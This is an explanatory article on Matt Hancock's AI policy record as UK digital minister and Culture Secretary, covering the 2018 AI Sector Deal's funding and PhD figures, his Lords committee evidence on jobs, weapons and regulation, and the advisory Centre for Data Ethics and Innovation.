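# Matt Hancock on AI policy and ethics as UK digital minister and Culture Secretary

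## How did AI become part of Matt Hancock's job, and what did the 2018 AI Sector Deal commit?

Matt Hancock, a former Conservative politician, worked on digital policy in the UK government from July 2016 to July 2018, first as a minister of state and then as Culture Secretary. In those two years the government put together its first national programme for artificial intelligence (AI). The main product was the AI Sector Deal of April 2018, an agreement between government and industry on funding, skills and data, which ministers advertised as worth £1 billion. Hancock launched the deal and co-signed its foreword, though much of its content came from another department, two outside reviewers and the public bodies that fund research.

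In an October 2017 speech, *The Seven Pillars of the Digital Strategy*, Hancock recalled that his first job was fixing the millennium bug at his family's software company, and that the firm would have collapsed one week in the early 1990s if one customer's cheque had not arrived. After working for the family firm, he became an economist at the Bank of England, and in 2005 he joined the office of George Osborne, then shadow chancellor, where he became chief of staff. He was elected MP for West Suffolk in 2010, held several junior posts under David Cameron and became Minister for the Cabinet Office in May 2015. Theresa May made him Minister of State for Digital and Culture on 15 July 2016 and promoted him to Culture Secretary on 8 January 2018, replacing Karen Bradley. He became Health Secretary on 9 July 2018, resigned on 26 June 2021 after breaching COVID-19 distancing rules, and left Parliament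 in 2024 without seeking re-election.

In the 2017 speech, Hancock called himself the UK's first Minister for Digital. Whether he was the first depends on the exact title, because Holyrood's *New digital minister Matt Hancock faces calls for digital strategy* (2016) reported that he was succeeding Ed Vaizey, who had held the post for two years. Hancock's department added "Digital" to its name in 2017, becoming the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS).

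### Two departments, one programme

DCMS always shared responsibility for AI with the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy (BEIS), led by Greg Clark. DCMS looked after the digital economy, broadband and the law on personal data. BEIS ran the government's industrial strategy and oversaw the public research budget, which held most of the money for AI. The two departments issued the announcements together and both answered questions. *Letter from Sam Gyimah MP and Margot James MP to Lord Clement-Jones* (Gyimah and James, 2018) was the covering letter for the government's reply to the House of Lords committee on AI in June 2018. Gyimah was the science minister at BEIS, and James had taken over Hancock's old job at DCMS.

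AI became part of this shared programme through the Digital Strategy, which DCMS published on 1 March 2017. A few days earlier, the UK government's *£17 million boost for the UK's booming artificial intelligence sector* had announced the strategy's two AI measures. One was a review of how the industry could grow, led by Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, and Jérôme Pesenti, who ran the technology division of the company BenevolentAI. The other was £17.3 million in research grants. The announcement quoted two ministers, Bradley and Clark.

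The grants were modest and mostly for robotics. According to *The digital sectors*, the relevant chapter of the UK government's strategy, they would fund a Manchester-led project on robots that can work inside nuclear facilities, research on surgical micro-robotics at Imperial College London, and a national network of robotics researchers, which would receive £6.5 million. The chapter also explained that in a "sector deal" under the industrial strategy, an industry could bring the government a plan for its own growth, and the two sides would agree what each would do, which might include removing a regulation.

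Bradley, as Secretary of State, presented the strategy in public, and Hancock announced it to Parliament. The written statement from Hancock (2017) focuses on connectivity, digital skills and online safety. It mentions AI once, as an episode in Britain's history of invention, and leaves out both the review and the grants. A week later, Hancock was asked in a parliamentary question how AI would affect the workplace. In *Employment*, Hancock (2017) pointed to a report from the Government Office for Science, the new review, and work on supporting people through their careers. This evidence suggests that AI was a small part of his brief in early 2017.

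Hall and Pesenti published their report, with 18 recommendations, on 15 October 2017. Pesenti, quoted in the UK government's *Industry-led review details plans to supercharge UK Artificial Intelligence (AI) industry* (2017), summarised them as better access to data, a greater supply of skilled people and wider use of AI. The recommendations included an industry-funded master's programme, conversion courses for graduates of other subjects, and turning the Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for data science, into a national institute for AI as well. The review also proposed data trusts, which are agreed terms and oversight under which organisations share data. Robotics was outside the review's remit, and schools apparently were too. The Labour MP Liam Byrne later told the Commons that Pesenti had said the government forbade him to look at the maths curriculum.

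The press release again quoted Bradley and Clark, not Hancock. He welcomed the report that week in the speech on the seven pillars, calling it "stunning" and promising to work with its authors to carry it out.

In November 2017 Clark's department, BEIS, published the Industrial Strategy White Paper, which named four "Grand Challenges": AI and data, clean growth, the future of mobility and an ageing society. The UK government later described these to the Lords committee as areas of "seismic global change" that the country had to respond to and lead in. Being named a Grand Challenge brought AI some funding, including £20 million to develop its use in services such as law and insurance, and made a sector deal part of national economic policy. By the time officials had finished the deal, Hancock was in the cabinet and could sign it as Clark's equal.

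### What the deal contained

Hancock, Clark, Hall and Pesenti signed the foreword to the UK government's *Artificial Intelligence Sector Deal*, published on 26 April 2018. Most of the deal turns the review's recommendations into commitments. On skills, the government promised more doctoral places, a fellowship scheme named after Alan Turing, starting with ten fellows, and training for up to 8,000 computer science teachers. Industry would fund master's degrees, initially for 200 students a year. On data, the government promised to publish more public datasets in a form suited to machine learning and to explore data trusts with industry. The Turing Institute and the Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates the use of personal data, would write guidance on explaining decisions made with AI.

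Some commitments went well beyond AI. The deal counted doubling "exceptional talent" visas to 2,000 a year among its commitments, but scientists, engineers and artists could apply for those too. It also cited more than £1 billion for broadband and 5G and a £2.5 billion investment fund at the state-owned British Business Bank. When Byrne asked whether the fund was for AI or for innovation in general, James (2018) replied in *Artificial Intelligence Sector Deal* that it was new money for technology start-ups and growing firms, which implies that it was not reserved for AI.

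The deal also created an AI Council and an Office for AI to run the programme. The Council, made up of people from industry and universities, would advise ministers and help move the work forward. The Office, a unit of civil servants shared between DCMS and BEIS, would carry out the deal and report to the Council on progress. A separate Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation would advise on the ethical use of data.

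### Taking the £1 billion apart

In *Matt Hancock speaking at the launch of the AI Sector Deal*, Hancock said the agreement committed government and industry "to the tune of a billion pounds". The deal's own figure is up to £0.95 billion, made up of up to £603 million in newly allocated funding from government, industry and universities, and up to £342 million from existing budgets. A further £250 million for connected and autonomous vehicles was not included in the total.

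Lord Clement-Jones, the Liberal Democrat peer who had chaired the Lords committee, asked that afternoon how much of the money was new. Ashton (2018), the DCMS minister in the Lords, called the question valid and divided the new money almost exactly in half.

| Part of the package | Amount |
|---|---|
| New money from government | about £300m |
| New money from "industry and the sector" | about £303m |
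| Money already in existing budgets | up to £342m |
| Total | up to £945m |

New public money therefore made up a little under a third of the headline figure. If the existing budgets were all public, as seems likely, the state's total share was about two-thirds.

Even these categories are imprecise. Ashton gave two examples of money from the sector. One was £35 million from Global Brain, a Japanese venture capital firm, but the deal describes this as a plan to invest over five years in start-ups working on AI, blockchain, robotics and several other fields. The other was £10 million from Cambridge for a supercomputer. The deal describes that machine as a partnership between the university and two research councils, which are public funders, so at least some of the "industry" half was taxpayers' money. On the public side, the deal lists £42 million for the Turing Institute, the same figure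 the Digital Strategy had given for the institute's government funding a year before.

The billion-pound figure isn't false, and the executive summary lists both the £603 million and the £342 million. But a listener who heard "a billion pounds" at Imperial College and took it for new government spending would have overestimated that spending by a factor of three.

### Taking the 1,000 PhDs apart

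Ministers and press officers used the figure of 1,000 PhDs to mean different things. The UK government's *Tech sector backs British AI industry with multi million pound investment* (2018), the press release for the launch, promised "1,000 new government funded AI PhDs". The deal's more specific promise was an additional 200 doctoral studentships a year by 2020–21, rising after that, so that by 2025 the government would be supporting at least 1,000 places at any one time.

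The number of people in training at once is different from the number starting each year. If a doctorate takes about four years, keeping 1,000 places filled requires roughly 250 new students a year. An intake of 200 a year adds up to 1,000 students after five years, but only about 800 of them are in training at the same time. The wording also became less precise in Parliament. James told the Commons that there would be 200 additional PhDs "by 2021", omitting the words "a year". Ashton read out the fuller version, then, in answer to questions, spoke of 1,000 extra PhDs by 2025, including 450 by 2021.

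The government followed the looser reading. In February 2019, according to its report *AI Sector Deal one year on*, ministers announced 16 centres for doctoral training that would produce 1,000 new PhDs over five years, an average of 200 a year. This was a real expansion, since the deal put annual enrolment in the field at just under 400 in 2015. The centres alone would not fill 1,000 places at once, but AI students also draw on other public funding, so the original target may still have been met.

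Later governments funded more centres. As science secretary, Donelan (2024) told a Lords committee that public investment was £100 million for the 16 centres of 2018 and £117 million for 12 more in 2023, enough together for up to 1,900 students. Five further centres would bring recruitment to at least 230 students a year. With four-year courses, that would mean about 920 students at a time, close to the number in the deal, but the total would be reached some years after 2025.

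### Was it enough?

Opposition MPs and peers mostly supported the deal's direction but thought it too small. Byrne complained that *The Times* had seen the plans before Parliament, and said the announcement contained no new money, only cash already given to the research councils. He contrasted it with the £1 billion that, by his figures, President Macron had just announced for AI in France. In the Lords, Clement-Jones called the deal "a packaging up for the sector" of earlier promises and described 200 new PhDs as the bare minimum. In the trade press, UKAuthority's *New document highlights £1 billion funding to promote development of artificial intelligence* also said that the document reiterated several measures already announced.

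Byrne's "no new money" and Ashton's £300 million may describe the same sum. "Newly allocated" can mean that a research council has set aside part of its existing budget for AI, which gives AI researchers new money without extra spending by the Treasury. The comparison with France is less favourable to the government than it first appears, because a headline figure that includes about £300 million of private investment shouldn't be compared with a state programme. If Macron's £1 billion was all public and all new, the British equivalent was less than a third as large.

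James did not dispute the French figure. She said the government was delighted to see France taking an interest, and pointed out that the consultancy Oxford Insights had ranked the UK first in the OECD for government readiness to use AI. That was a fair point about where the country started, but it has little bearing on whether the country was spending enough, because the ranking measures how prepared governments are to use AI in public services.

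The Labour peer Lord Stevenson extended the complaint to research in general. The deal repeated a target of raising research and development spending to 2.4% of GDP by 2027. Stevenson noted that Sweden, Austria, Germany, Belgium and Finland already spent more than 2.5%, and South Korea more than 4%, and asked why a country that wanted to lead should aim so low. Ashton's reply covered skills, visas, broadband and funding, but did not address the target.

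In April 2018 ministers had justified the programme with a forecast from the accountancy firm PwC of an extra 10% of GDP by 2030. Lord Giddens, a sociologist and Labour peer, told Ashton that he was deeply sceptical of such statistics because productivity had so far declined during the digital revolution. Ashton answered with the example of the airline KLM, which had doubled the number of text inquiries it handled in a year while adding only 6% more staff to deal with them. One company's customer service is weak evidence for a claim about the whole economy, and Ashton said only that AI had the potential to raise productivity "if it is handled properly".

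### What the deal delivered

In May 2021, three years after the launch and long after Hancock had left DCMS, the UK government published *Achievements under the AI Sector Deal*. It reports the 16 doctoral centres, £46 million for Turing fellowships and up to 2,500 places on conversion courses in AI and data science, with up to 1,000 scholarships. It lists 18 companies and organisations that had funded master's places or work placements, but does not give the number of students they funded, so readers cannot use it to check whether the target of 200 a year was met. Three pilots tested data trusts, covering the illegal wildlife trade, food waste and public services in the London borough of Greenwich. The guidance on explaining AI decisions was published as promised.

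The 2021 account shows a respectable amount of activity, and the skills commitments in particular led to funded courses. It is weaker as evidence of results. The deal required the Office for AI to agree measures of success for each part of the plan, but the account consists almost entirely of things announced, funded or published. It has no figures for productivity, the number of firms using AI or where the new graduates went. It also includes later projects that the deal had not promised, including a £210 million computing centre in north-west England run with IBM.

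The AI Council started more slowly than planned. The deal scheduled the Council's first meeting for the second quarter of 2018. ITPro's *AI will power Britain's post-Brexit boom, says Matt Hancock* reported that Hancock, while still Culture Secretary, had announced three advisers: Hall, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis and entrepreneur Tabitha Goldstaub. Goldstaub became the Council's chair. The government did not name the full membership until May 2019, ten months after Hancock had moved to health. In January 2021 the Council published an *AI Roadmap*, which made recommendations for national strategy. That September the UK government's *National AI Strategy* replaced the Sector Deal as the main statement of policy. It credited the deal and the Industrial Strategy with supporting many of the country's successes in AI.

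In February 2023 Rishi Sunak's government ended the two departments' shared control of AI. It broke up BEIS, took digital policy away from DCMS and put science and AI under a new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The Office for AI moved there and joined the department's AI policy staff, and the government closed the AI Council the same year. The deal stayed on the official website until June 2025, when the Labour government withdrew it in favour of a new industrial strategy.

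## What did Hancock say about the risks and benefits of AI?

Hancock gave the fullest account of his views on AI on 12 December 2017, while he was still Minister of State for Digital. He was speaking to a House of Lords committee appointed that June to consider the economic, ethical and social implications of AI. Lord Henley, a junior minister at BEIS, appeared alongside him. In the UK Parliament transcript, Hancock comes across as optimistic about AI's economic effects, willing to discuss harms, and confident that existing laws and regulators could deal with most of them. The peers challenged that confidence with questions about takeovers, large technology companies, jobs, weapons and regulation. He described the risks in more detail in speeches after he joined the cabinet in January 2018.

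### The case for AI

Hancock set out his economic argument most clearly at the launch of the Sector Deal in April 2018. He said that an apple is gone once you have eaten it and a bridge you build remains a bridge, but AI is "compound" because the system stays with you, learns and improves. He also cited an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that AI could add between $3.5 trillion and $5 trillion of value across 19 industries. He made the same point about learning when he opened a cybersecurity centre in east London, saying that AI "learns itself and gets better every single day", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Integral to Our Economy & Society, says DCMS Secretary of State*.

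This is partly right, because a product that collects data as people use it can improve, attract more users and so collect more data. But few AI systems in 2018 got better every day by themselves. Engineers usually trained a model, left it unchanged while it was in use and had to retrain it when conditions changed, so it needed maintenance, as a bridge does. If the gains do compound, the companies with the most data will pull further ahead, which makes some of Hancock's answers on competition harder to defend.

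Hancock gave more modest examples at the hearing, when Viscount Ridley asked what AI could do for public services. He mentioned chatbots already in use in local government and software that detects fraud, and thought planning and traffic management might come next. He said culture was one of the biggest barriers, because it is always easier to run things the way you did yesterday. He also wanted a "solutions-oriented procurement system", in which the state would invite new ideas for solving a problem when it buys technology, instead of ordering the same thing as last time.

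### Was the UK leading the world?

Hancock opened the hearing with the news that Oxford Insights had that day put the UK at the top of a "world readiness index" for adopting AI. He took this as confirmation that the country was leading the world. But the ranking, which Margot James later cited in the Commons, covered only how ready OECD governments were to use AI in public services. China is not an OECD member. Hancock gave the narrower description himself at the Sector Deal launch four months later. Ridley pointed out at the hearing that the UK ranked highly partly because the government had succeeded in putting its services online, which is to its credit but provides little evidence about British companies or infrastructure.

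Lord Hollick said that only 1.7% of UK premises had a fibre-optic connection in 2016, against 53% in Japan and 36% in China. Hancock replied that Britain had chosen to run fibre to street cabinets to bring fast broadband to as many people as possible, and that 95% of premises would have access to it by the end of the year. He agreed that the country now needed to "get on with" full fibre. Hollick asked how many premises would have it in five years, and Hancock said the government had not put a figure on it.

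Other peers found similar gaps, which showed how little of the economy the ranking covered, though they did not disprove it. Lord St John of Bletso said that almost 45% of small and medium-sized businesses still kept records with pen and paper. Henley replied that firms that did not adapt would probably go out of business. Baroness Rock asked how AI companies would recruit after Brexit, and Hancock cited the doubling of "exceptional talent" visas. Ridley suggested also adding AI jobs to the shortage list for ordinary skilled-worker visas, and Hancock offered to pass the idea to the Home Office.

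### Takeovers and large technology companies

The film producer and Labour peer Lord Puttnam was not surprised that the UK ranked first for take-up. He said it had always been a very good country to sell innovation into but was poor at building and keeping large companies. Big American firms, he said, were buying its most promising AI start-ups. He called the example of ARM, the Cambridge chip designer that the Japanese group SoftBank bought in 2016, tragic.

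"One person's sale is another person's investment," Hancock answered. He said that founders who sell a company put the money into new ones, and that Silicon Valley was strong because it had started this cycle a generation earlier. He added that ARM was expanding in the UK. Puttnam asked why Britain did not use golden shares, which let a government block the sale of a company when it thinks the public interest is at stake. Hancock said that welcoming foreign investment sometimes meant letting people buy the equity. When Puttnam remarked that the British economy was nothing like as successful as Germany's, Hancock called that "a moot point".

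Hancock's argument about reinvestment is reasonable, and he could point to a policy that supported it. He said the British Business Bank had some part in about 40% of the capital at certain stages of the market. But Puttnam was also asking about control, which Hancock's answer did not address. A company's owner decides where it does its research and who can buy its technology, however much the previous owners reinvest. A golden share would give the government a say in a few of those decisions while leaving foreigners free to invest. Hancock did not explain why that would be a bad compromise.

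Hollick then asked whether the government would act to reduce the dominance of companies such as Google, which by his figures had over 70% of the search market. Hancock called this "a live question". He said the important question was whether a new company could enter the market, and described these firms as "both very large and very competitive". He added that the founders of many of these companies were libertarians who had believed that connecting more people was always good, and that the government wanted to temper that belief with a duty not to harm others. It would promote their freedom, but not "the freedom to trample on the freedom of others".

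Hancock said political philosophers had thought about this balance for two hundred years. He named none of them, but the idea is close to John Stuart Mill's harm principle, under which the state may restrict a person's freedom only to prevent harm to others. He used the idea again in January 2018, in *Matt Hancock's speech in Davos on Reimagining Policy-Making*, where he promised to move internet policy "from libertarian to liberal values". The principle works well when the harm is identifiable, such as terrorist propaganda or the abuse of a child. It is less useful against a dominant company, where the harm may be that a rival never gets started. Hollick had asked about market power, but Hancock spent most of his answer on online safety.

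### Jobs

Lord Giddens asked the ministers to assess AI's effect on work without repeating "homilies" about full employment or new jobs having always appeared in the past. Henley admitted he was worried, partly because two of his children worked in insurance. He then cited the Made Smarter review, led by the head of Siemens UK, which found that digital technology would create more jobs in industry than it destroyed.

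Hancock said that the jobs automation could replace "will go", and that the question was whether the country was doing enough to create new ones and support the people affected. The aim should be to "automate the work and humanise the jobs". He believed there were things only humans would ever do. He also told the committee that he was descended from Richard Hancock, a Luddite leader from a family of hand-weavers, who had led a mob of 1,000 in smashing looms across Nottinghamshire and was later sent to Australia. He hoped that modern Hancocks still sympathised with people whose jobs technology disrupted, while knowing that violence was not the answer.

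Giddens was not satisfied. He said farming had gone from employing 60% of the population to 1%, and manufacturing from 40% to 8% or 9%. Workers had moved into services, and if AI automated those too, there might be no fourth sector for them to enter. Henley offered to send him the Made Smarter review, but it was about industry, so it could not settle his question about services. Hancock said the government took the literature seriously, but that it now had to develop new jobs and train people for them whether or not "this time is different".

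That is a good answer for the first few years. Someone who loses a job next spring needs help finding another whatever happens to employment by 2040, and no minister in 2017 could know which future was coming. Over a longer period that answer fails, because retraining only helps if there are jobs to retrain for. If machines could do the new jobs as well and more cheaply, the government would need another way to get income to people without wages, and a new tax and welfare system takes years to design. Even if enough new jobs appear, they may go to other people. Richard Susskind, who writes about the future of the professions, warned the committee that lorry drivers made redundant by autonomous vehicles would rarely have the education to retrain as software engineers. The government could have begun with retraining while also deciding what evidence would show that this time *was* different,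 but Hancock did not suggest any such evidence.

Hancock held the same view the following April. In *Matt Hancock speaking at the Change Makers Summit*, he said there was "no point in trying to hold back the tide" of automation and promised support for people who had to retrain. He again mentioned the Luddites, this time alongside the cart drivers who had protested against the railways.

### Autonomous weapons

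Ridley asked about autonomous weapons, after a session the week before that he called "spooky". The Ministry of Defence defined an autonomous system as one "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". He asked whether that was still the government's definition and whether it should move closer to the ones other countries used.

Hancock answered neither. He said that there was no internationally agreed definition, that international humanitarian law was sufficient to regulate future weapons, and that the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons was the right place to discuss the matter. Ridley acknowledged that the subject was outside Hancock's department, and Hancock's answer matched the defence ministry's policy.

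The definition mattered because it determined what the UK had promised not to develop. The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence's *AI in the UK* (2018) quotes ministry guidance from September 2017, which said that the UK had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. The United States counted any weapon that, once activated, could select and engage targets without further human intervention. A British drone could meet the American definition and fall well short of the British one, so the promise ruled out very little that anyone could actually build. Humanitarian law would still apply to such a drone, as Hancock said, but it governs how armed forces may use a weapon and doesn't settle how much of the decision to kill a government should hand over to software.

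Hancock seemed to recognise this later. In his speech to a technology conference on 24 May 2018, *Matt Hancock speaking at VivaTech in Paris*, he asked what decisions, "if any", people could leave to an algorithm on the battlefield.

### Regulation

In the last formal question of the hearing, Hollick said AI raised problems of explaining decisions and deciding who was liable for them, and asked whether existing regulators could cope or AI needed its own regulator. He also asked how the NHS could get proper value for its data, but neither minister replied to that part.

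Hancock preferred to rely on existing regulators. He argued that AI already had a regulator at its core because it was a "big-data technology" and the Information Commissioner's Office regulated the use of data. Every other regulator would have to understand what AI meant for its own sector. Ridley compared AI to electricity, which has no single regulator for all its uses, and Hancock called the point "mission-critical".

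Hancock modelled his approach on the Financial Conduct Authority's regulatory sandbox, in which companies test products on real customers under supervision, without first meeting all the usual requirements. He wanted regulators to start from "yes, so long as you show me how it's working", and to write formal rules once they had seen the results. If regulators insisted on proof first, a company might never be able to gather it. A £10 million fund would help regulators to work this way, and at Davos he said the ICO and the Civil Aviation Authority were already adopting the approach.

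The electricity comparison is a strong argument against a single AI regulator, since a medical scanner and a trading program can go wrong in different ways. The argument about the ICO is weaker, because the ICO regulates the use of personal data and an AI system that controls a warehouse robot may use none. Sandboxes are best for products whose failures are small, visible and reversible, as they are for many financial apps. Hancock did not say who would be responsible for a system that crossed several sectors, or for one whose first serious failure could not be undone.

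By spring Hancock was describing the risks more concretely. At the Change Makers Summit he asked whether companies should predict people's sexuality and ethnicity and adjust their services accordingly, and whether an algorithm should choose whom to save in a car crash. In Paris he said that people were entrusting more and more decisions to complex and sometimes opaque algorithms. He asked what to do if those algorithms reflected gender and racial biases, and how people would know whether they were talking to a human or an AI assistant. He said that "now is the time to create the laws and the norms" for AI. He went further than in his December evidence, but he raised these problems as questions and left most of the answers to the planned Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation.

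### The risk that nobody raised

Nobody at the hearing mentioned that humans might lose control of AI systems more capable than themselves and be unable to correct them. The committee knew about this idea, having heard at its first session from Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, a well-known book on the subject. Hancock did not raise it at Davos, the Change Makers Summit, the Sector Deal launch or VivaTech either. In its report, the committee concluded that the real risks of AI were "far more mundane" than superintelligent machines, though still pressing, which was a common view in Westminster at the time.

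Ministers now put the risk of losing control of AI first. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech from October 2026, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), spoke of crossing "the threshold into the age of super intelligence" and said that Britain must build machines that leave human beings in charge. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he warned that AI was approaching the point where it could improve itself without human direction, and he proposed an international safety agreement, the "Manchester Compact", for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

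Hancock could hardly have made such a speech about the systems of 2018. Still, he most admired AI's ability to keep improving, which is related to the quality Burnham called dangerous. Hancock meant software that learns from data, while Burnham meant AI that builds its own successors. Hancock treated improvement as purely a benefit and did not ask whether people would always be able to direct it.

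### What the committee and the government concluded

The Lords committee published its report on 16 April 2018, ten days before the Sector Deal. The government replied in June, when Hancock was Culture Secretary. Clark presented the reply to Parliament on behalf of both departments and the Office for AI.

The committee largely agreed with Hancock on regulation. It decided that "blanket AI-specific regulation, at this stage, would be inappropriate" and that existing regulators were best placed to act. Some witnesses had called for new rules immediately, but few could say what the rules should be. In the *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee's Report* (2018), ministers accepted the committee's conclusions and promised a working group to look for areas where regulation had to adapt. The committee had also wanted the National Audit Office to advise on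 whether regulators, especially the ICO, had enough money. Ministers listed their new funds but did not take up that suggestion.

The committee and the government disagreed more about what to require of AI systems. The committee thought it unacceptable to use a system that could substantially affect someone's life unless the system could fully explain its decisions, even if this requirement delayed some uses of deep learning. The government replied that too much emphasis on transparency might deter development. It also said it would let businesses decide, for the time being, whether to tell consumers when AI was being used. The government chose not to impose a rule on either problem, both of which Hancock had raised in Paris a month earlier.

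The committee called forecasts about jobs "inevitably speculative" and asked for continuous analysis of how AI was changing work. The estimates it had seen of jobs at risk in developed economies ranged from 10% to 50% over the next 10 to 20 years. The government said it was working out which sectors AI would disrupt and when. It cited the Made Smarter estimate of a net gain of 175,000 jobs and added that, "while not a guarantee", history showed that new technologies create new jobs. Giddens had asked ministers not to rely on this argument. The main policy was a National Retraining Scheme, which the committee supported and wanted industry to match the government in funding. Ministers said only that they would consider how best to fund it.

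The Lords committee quoted most of Hancock's answer on weapons and said it was encouraged by his willingness to consider a change of policy, although he had not offered one. It recommended that a panel of military and AI experts bring the British definition of autonomous weapons into line with other countries' within eight months. The Ministry of Defence replied that it had "no plans to change the definition". In 2023 another Lords committee found that the UK's lack of an operational definition was making it hard to form meaningful policy. *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* reprints this conclusion.

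In December, St John asked Hancock whether the world needed to agree standards for AI, and whether Britain could lead the effort. He answered "yes, yes and yes we can". The committee then recommended a global summit in London by the end of 2019. In its reply, the government described its new AI bodies and the Sector Deal but did not commit to holding a summit.

Peers returned to the subject in October 2020, when Hancock was Health Secretary. At a hearing recorded in the House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Artificial Intelligence Committee* (2020), the science minister Amanda Solloway said the UK was third in the world for AI, behind the United States and China. She was using a different index from Hancock's, so this does not show a decline. Lord Hollick asked whether a framework for ethical AI should have legal force. Caroline Dinenage, who now had Hancock's old job as digital minister, said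 existing legal instruments were "sufficient for now" and pointed to data protection and equality law. Lord Clement-Jones asked which uses of AI might be early candidates for new regulation. Lorna Gratton, a senior DCMS official, had no specific suggestions and said each sector's regulator was best placed to decide.

The peers published their follow-up report, *No Room for Complacency*, that December. The Lords did not debate it until 25 May 2022, 17 months later (Hansard, 2022).

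## Why was AI ethics given an advisory body while data and online safety got binding law?

The Conservatives had settled on this division by May 2017, seven months before Hancock explained it to the Lords committee. *The Conservative and Unionist Party Manifesto 2017* (2017) promised an expert Data Use and Ethics Commission "to advise regulators and parliament" on how organisations use data and how to prevent its abuse. It also promised a new law for personal data and, for online safety, a "sanctions regime" that would let regulators fine or prosecute companies.

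On 29 June 2017, six weeks after the manifesto, the Royal Society and the British Academy, the UK's national academies for the sciences and for the humanities and social sciences, called for an independent body to oversee the use of data. Research Professional News reported that Hancock went on BBC radio the same day, agreed that data technologies needed "strong governance" and backed a body to advise the government. The Royal Statistical Society had been campaigning for something similar. The Nuffield Foundation, a research charity, later wrote in its *Response to the 2017 budget announcement* (2017) that the academies' recommendation had "in part led to" the new centre. The qualification is fair, since the manifesto promise came first.

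The Chancellor announced the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation in November. The commission proposed in the manifesto would have advised Parliament and regulators about abuse. The UK government's *Autumn Budget 2017* (2017) described a centre that would work with government, regulators and industry to "lay the foundations for AI adoption". Ministers still wanted it to deal with ethics, but they now also expected it to help the technology spread.

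The same paragraph of the Budget included over £75 million for AI, to carry out the Hall–Pesenti review's recommendations. Some reports mistook this for the centre's budget. The centre's own budget was £9 million, as the UK government stated when it launched the Sector Deal, and covered three years. For its first 12 months the centre had £2.5 million.

### What Hancock wanted it to do

Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford, asked Hancock at the December hearing how the government would earn public trust in AI. Hancock said this was the main reason for the centre. He wanted it to bring together technical experts "who know what can be done" and ethicists "who understand what should be done", and to make sure society kept up with the technology. It would also be a public advocate for AI's benefits "within reasonable bounds", according to the UK Parliament transcript. Combining these roles was awkward,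 because people may trust a watchdog less if it is also supposed to promote AI.

Hancock also wanted the centre to promote standards for sharing data. He said that standards written by regulators "become crusty" and that an arm's-length body could revise them faster. Lord Clement-Jones asked whether the ICO would enforce the standards, and Hancock said it would do so only if they were statutory. Voluntary standards are sensible for technical matters, because companies need their systems to exchange data and so have their own reasons to adopt them. But a company that would lose money by following a voluntary standard for fair recruitment software would have good reason to ignore it, and nobody could force the company to comply.

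Hancock said the centre should oversee the development of data trusts but need not run them. The government later gave the job jointly to the centre, the Office for AI and the AI Council.

Hancock's most interesting reason was that companies wanted some ethical questions answered but did not want to answer them themselves. A human driver makes a choice in a crash without spelling it out, but the maker of a driverless car has to write that choice into software. He thought it "perfectly reasonable" for companies to call this a social decision, not a commercial one. He was right that car makers shouldn't decide alone how to distribute the risk of death. But if society should make the decision, a committee of experts can only advise, and someone with democratic authority has to decide. This is roughly what happened. The centre published advice on driverless cars in 2022, and in 2024 Parliament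 passed a law requiring them to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

### The fertility regulator and the infrastructure commission

Hancock compared the centre to two existing bodies. He explained its purpose by comparing it to the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which he praised for leading the ethical thinking on fertility treatment and embryo research as well as handling the practical questions. The manifesto had also used embryology as its example of good British regulation. He said the centre's powers were "more like" those of the National Infrastructure Commission, which studies the country's long-term needs in transport, energy and other networks and "recommends changes rather than executing them".

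The comparison with the infrastructure commission is accurate, but the one with the HFEA leaves out the legal powers that are the main reason people trust it. The 1990 Act that created the HFEA makes it a crime for a clinic to create embryos without an HFEA licence, and forbids anyone to keep an embryo developing in the laboratory for more than 14 days. The HFEA can also inspect clinics and take away their licences, so patients don't have to rely on its ethical arguments. Hancock wanted the centre to earn the same sort of confidence with advice alone.

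Hancock could have made a better comparison with an earlier stage of the same history. In 1982 ministers asked a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock to consider fertility treatment and embryo research. Like the centre, it had no powers. Its 1984 report proposed both the licensing authority and the 14-day limit, and Parliament put them into law six years later. If the centre was meant to play the same role for AI, it made sense to start with advice, because in 2017 hardly anyone could say what an AI licence should require. There was also no obvious list of premises to inspect, as Viscount Ridley's comparison of AI with electricity implied. But Hancock did not say what would make the government move from advice to legislation on AI.

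### How the centre turned out

On 13 June 2018, DCMS opened a consultation on the centre and named Roger Taylor as its chair, as WiredGov's *Consultation on Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation launched* (2018) reported. Taylor had co-founded the healthcare data company Dr Foster and chaired Ofqual, England's exams regulator.

Hancock wrote the foreword to DCMS's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation Consultation* (2018). In the consultation, the department used his earlier argument for relying on existing regulators to justify making the centre advisory, and warned that over-regulation would stifle innovation. It also promised to put the centre on a statutory footing "as soon as possible", calling this critical to the centre's independence and authority. It suggested that the centre might need a legal power to request information.

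Hancock moved to the health department in July, while the consultation was still open. His successor, Jeremy Wright, launched the centre on 20 November. More than 100 organisations and individuals had responded to the consultation, most of them in favour. Some businesses thought the plan focused too much on ethics and not enough on innovation, while charities and academics doubted that the centre could both challenge bad practice and stay close to industry.

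In DCMS's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2018), Wright's reply to the consultation, the government promised to answer the centre's recommendations within six months. But the centre would begin as an advisory committee of DCMS, staffed by the department's civil servants, and would have to agree its yearly programme with the Culture Secretary. The government now promised a law at "the earliest appropriate opportunity", if ministers could get the approvals and parliamentary time.

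Taylor described the limits of the centre's powers to MPs in February 2019, in the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2019). The Labour MP Darren Jones asked what powers the centre would have if the Department for Work and Pensions refused to cooperate with it. "None," Taylor said, apart from the power to say publicly that the department had refused. Jones then told him about academics who had reviewed a police force's predictive software but could hardly draw conclusions, because the suppliers had claimed commercial confidentiality and the documents were so heavily redacted. Taylor agreed that in such cases the centre would have to work with regulators that could demand the documents. He also said that it needed more money to cover everything the public could reasonably expect of it.

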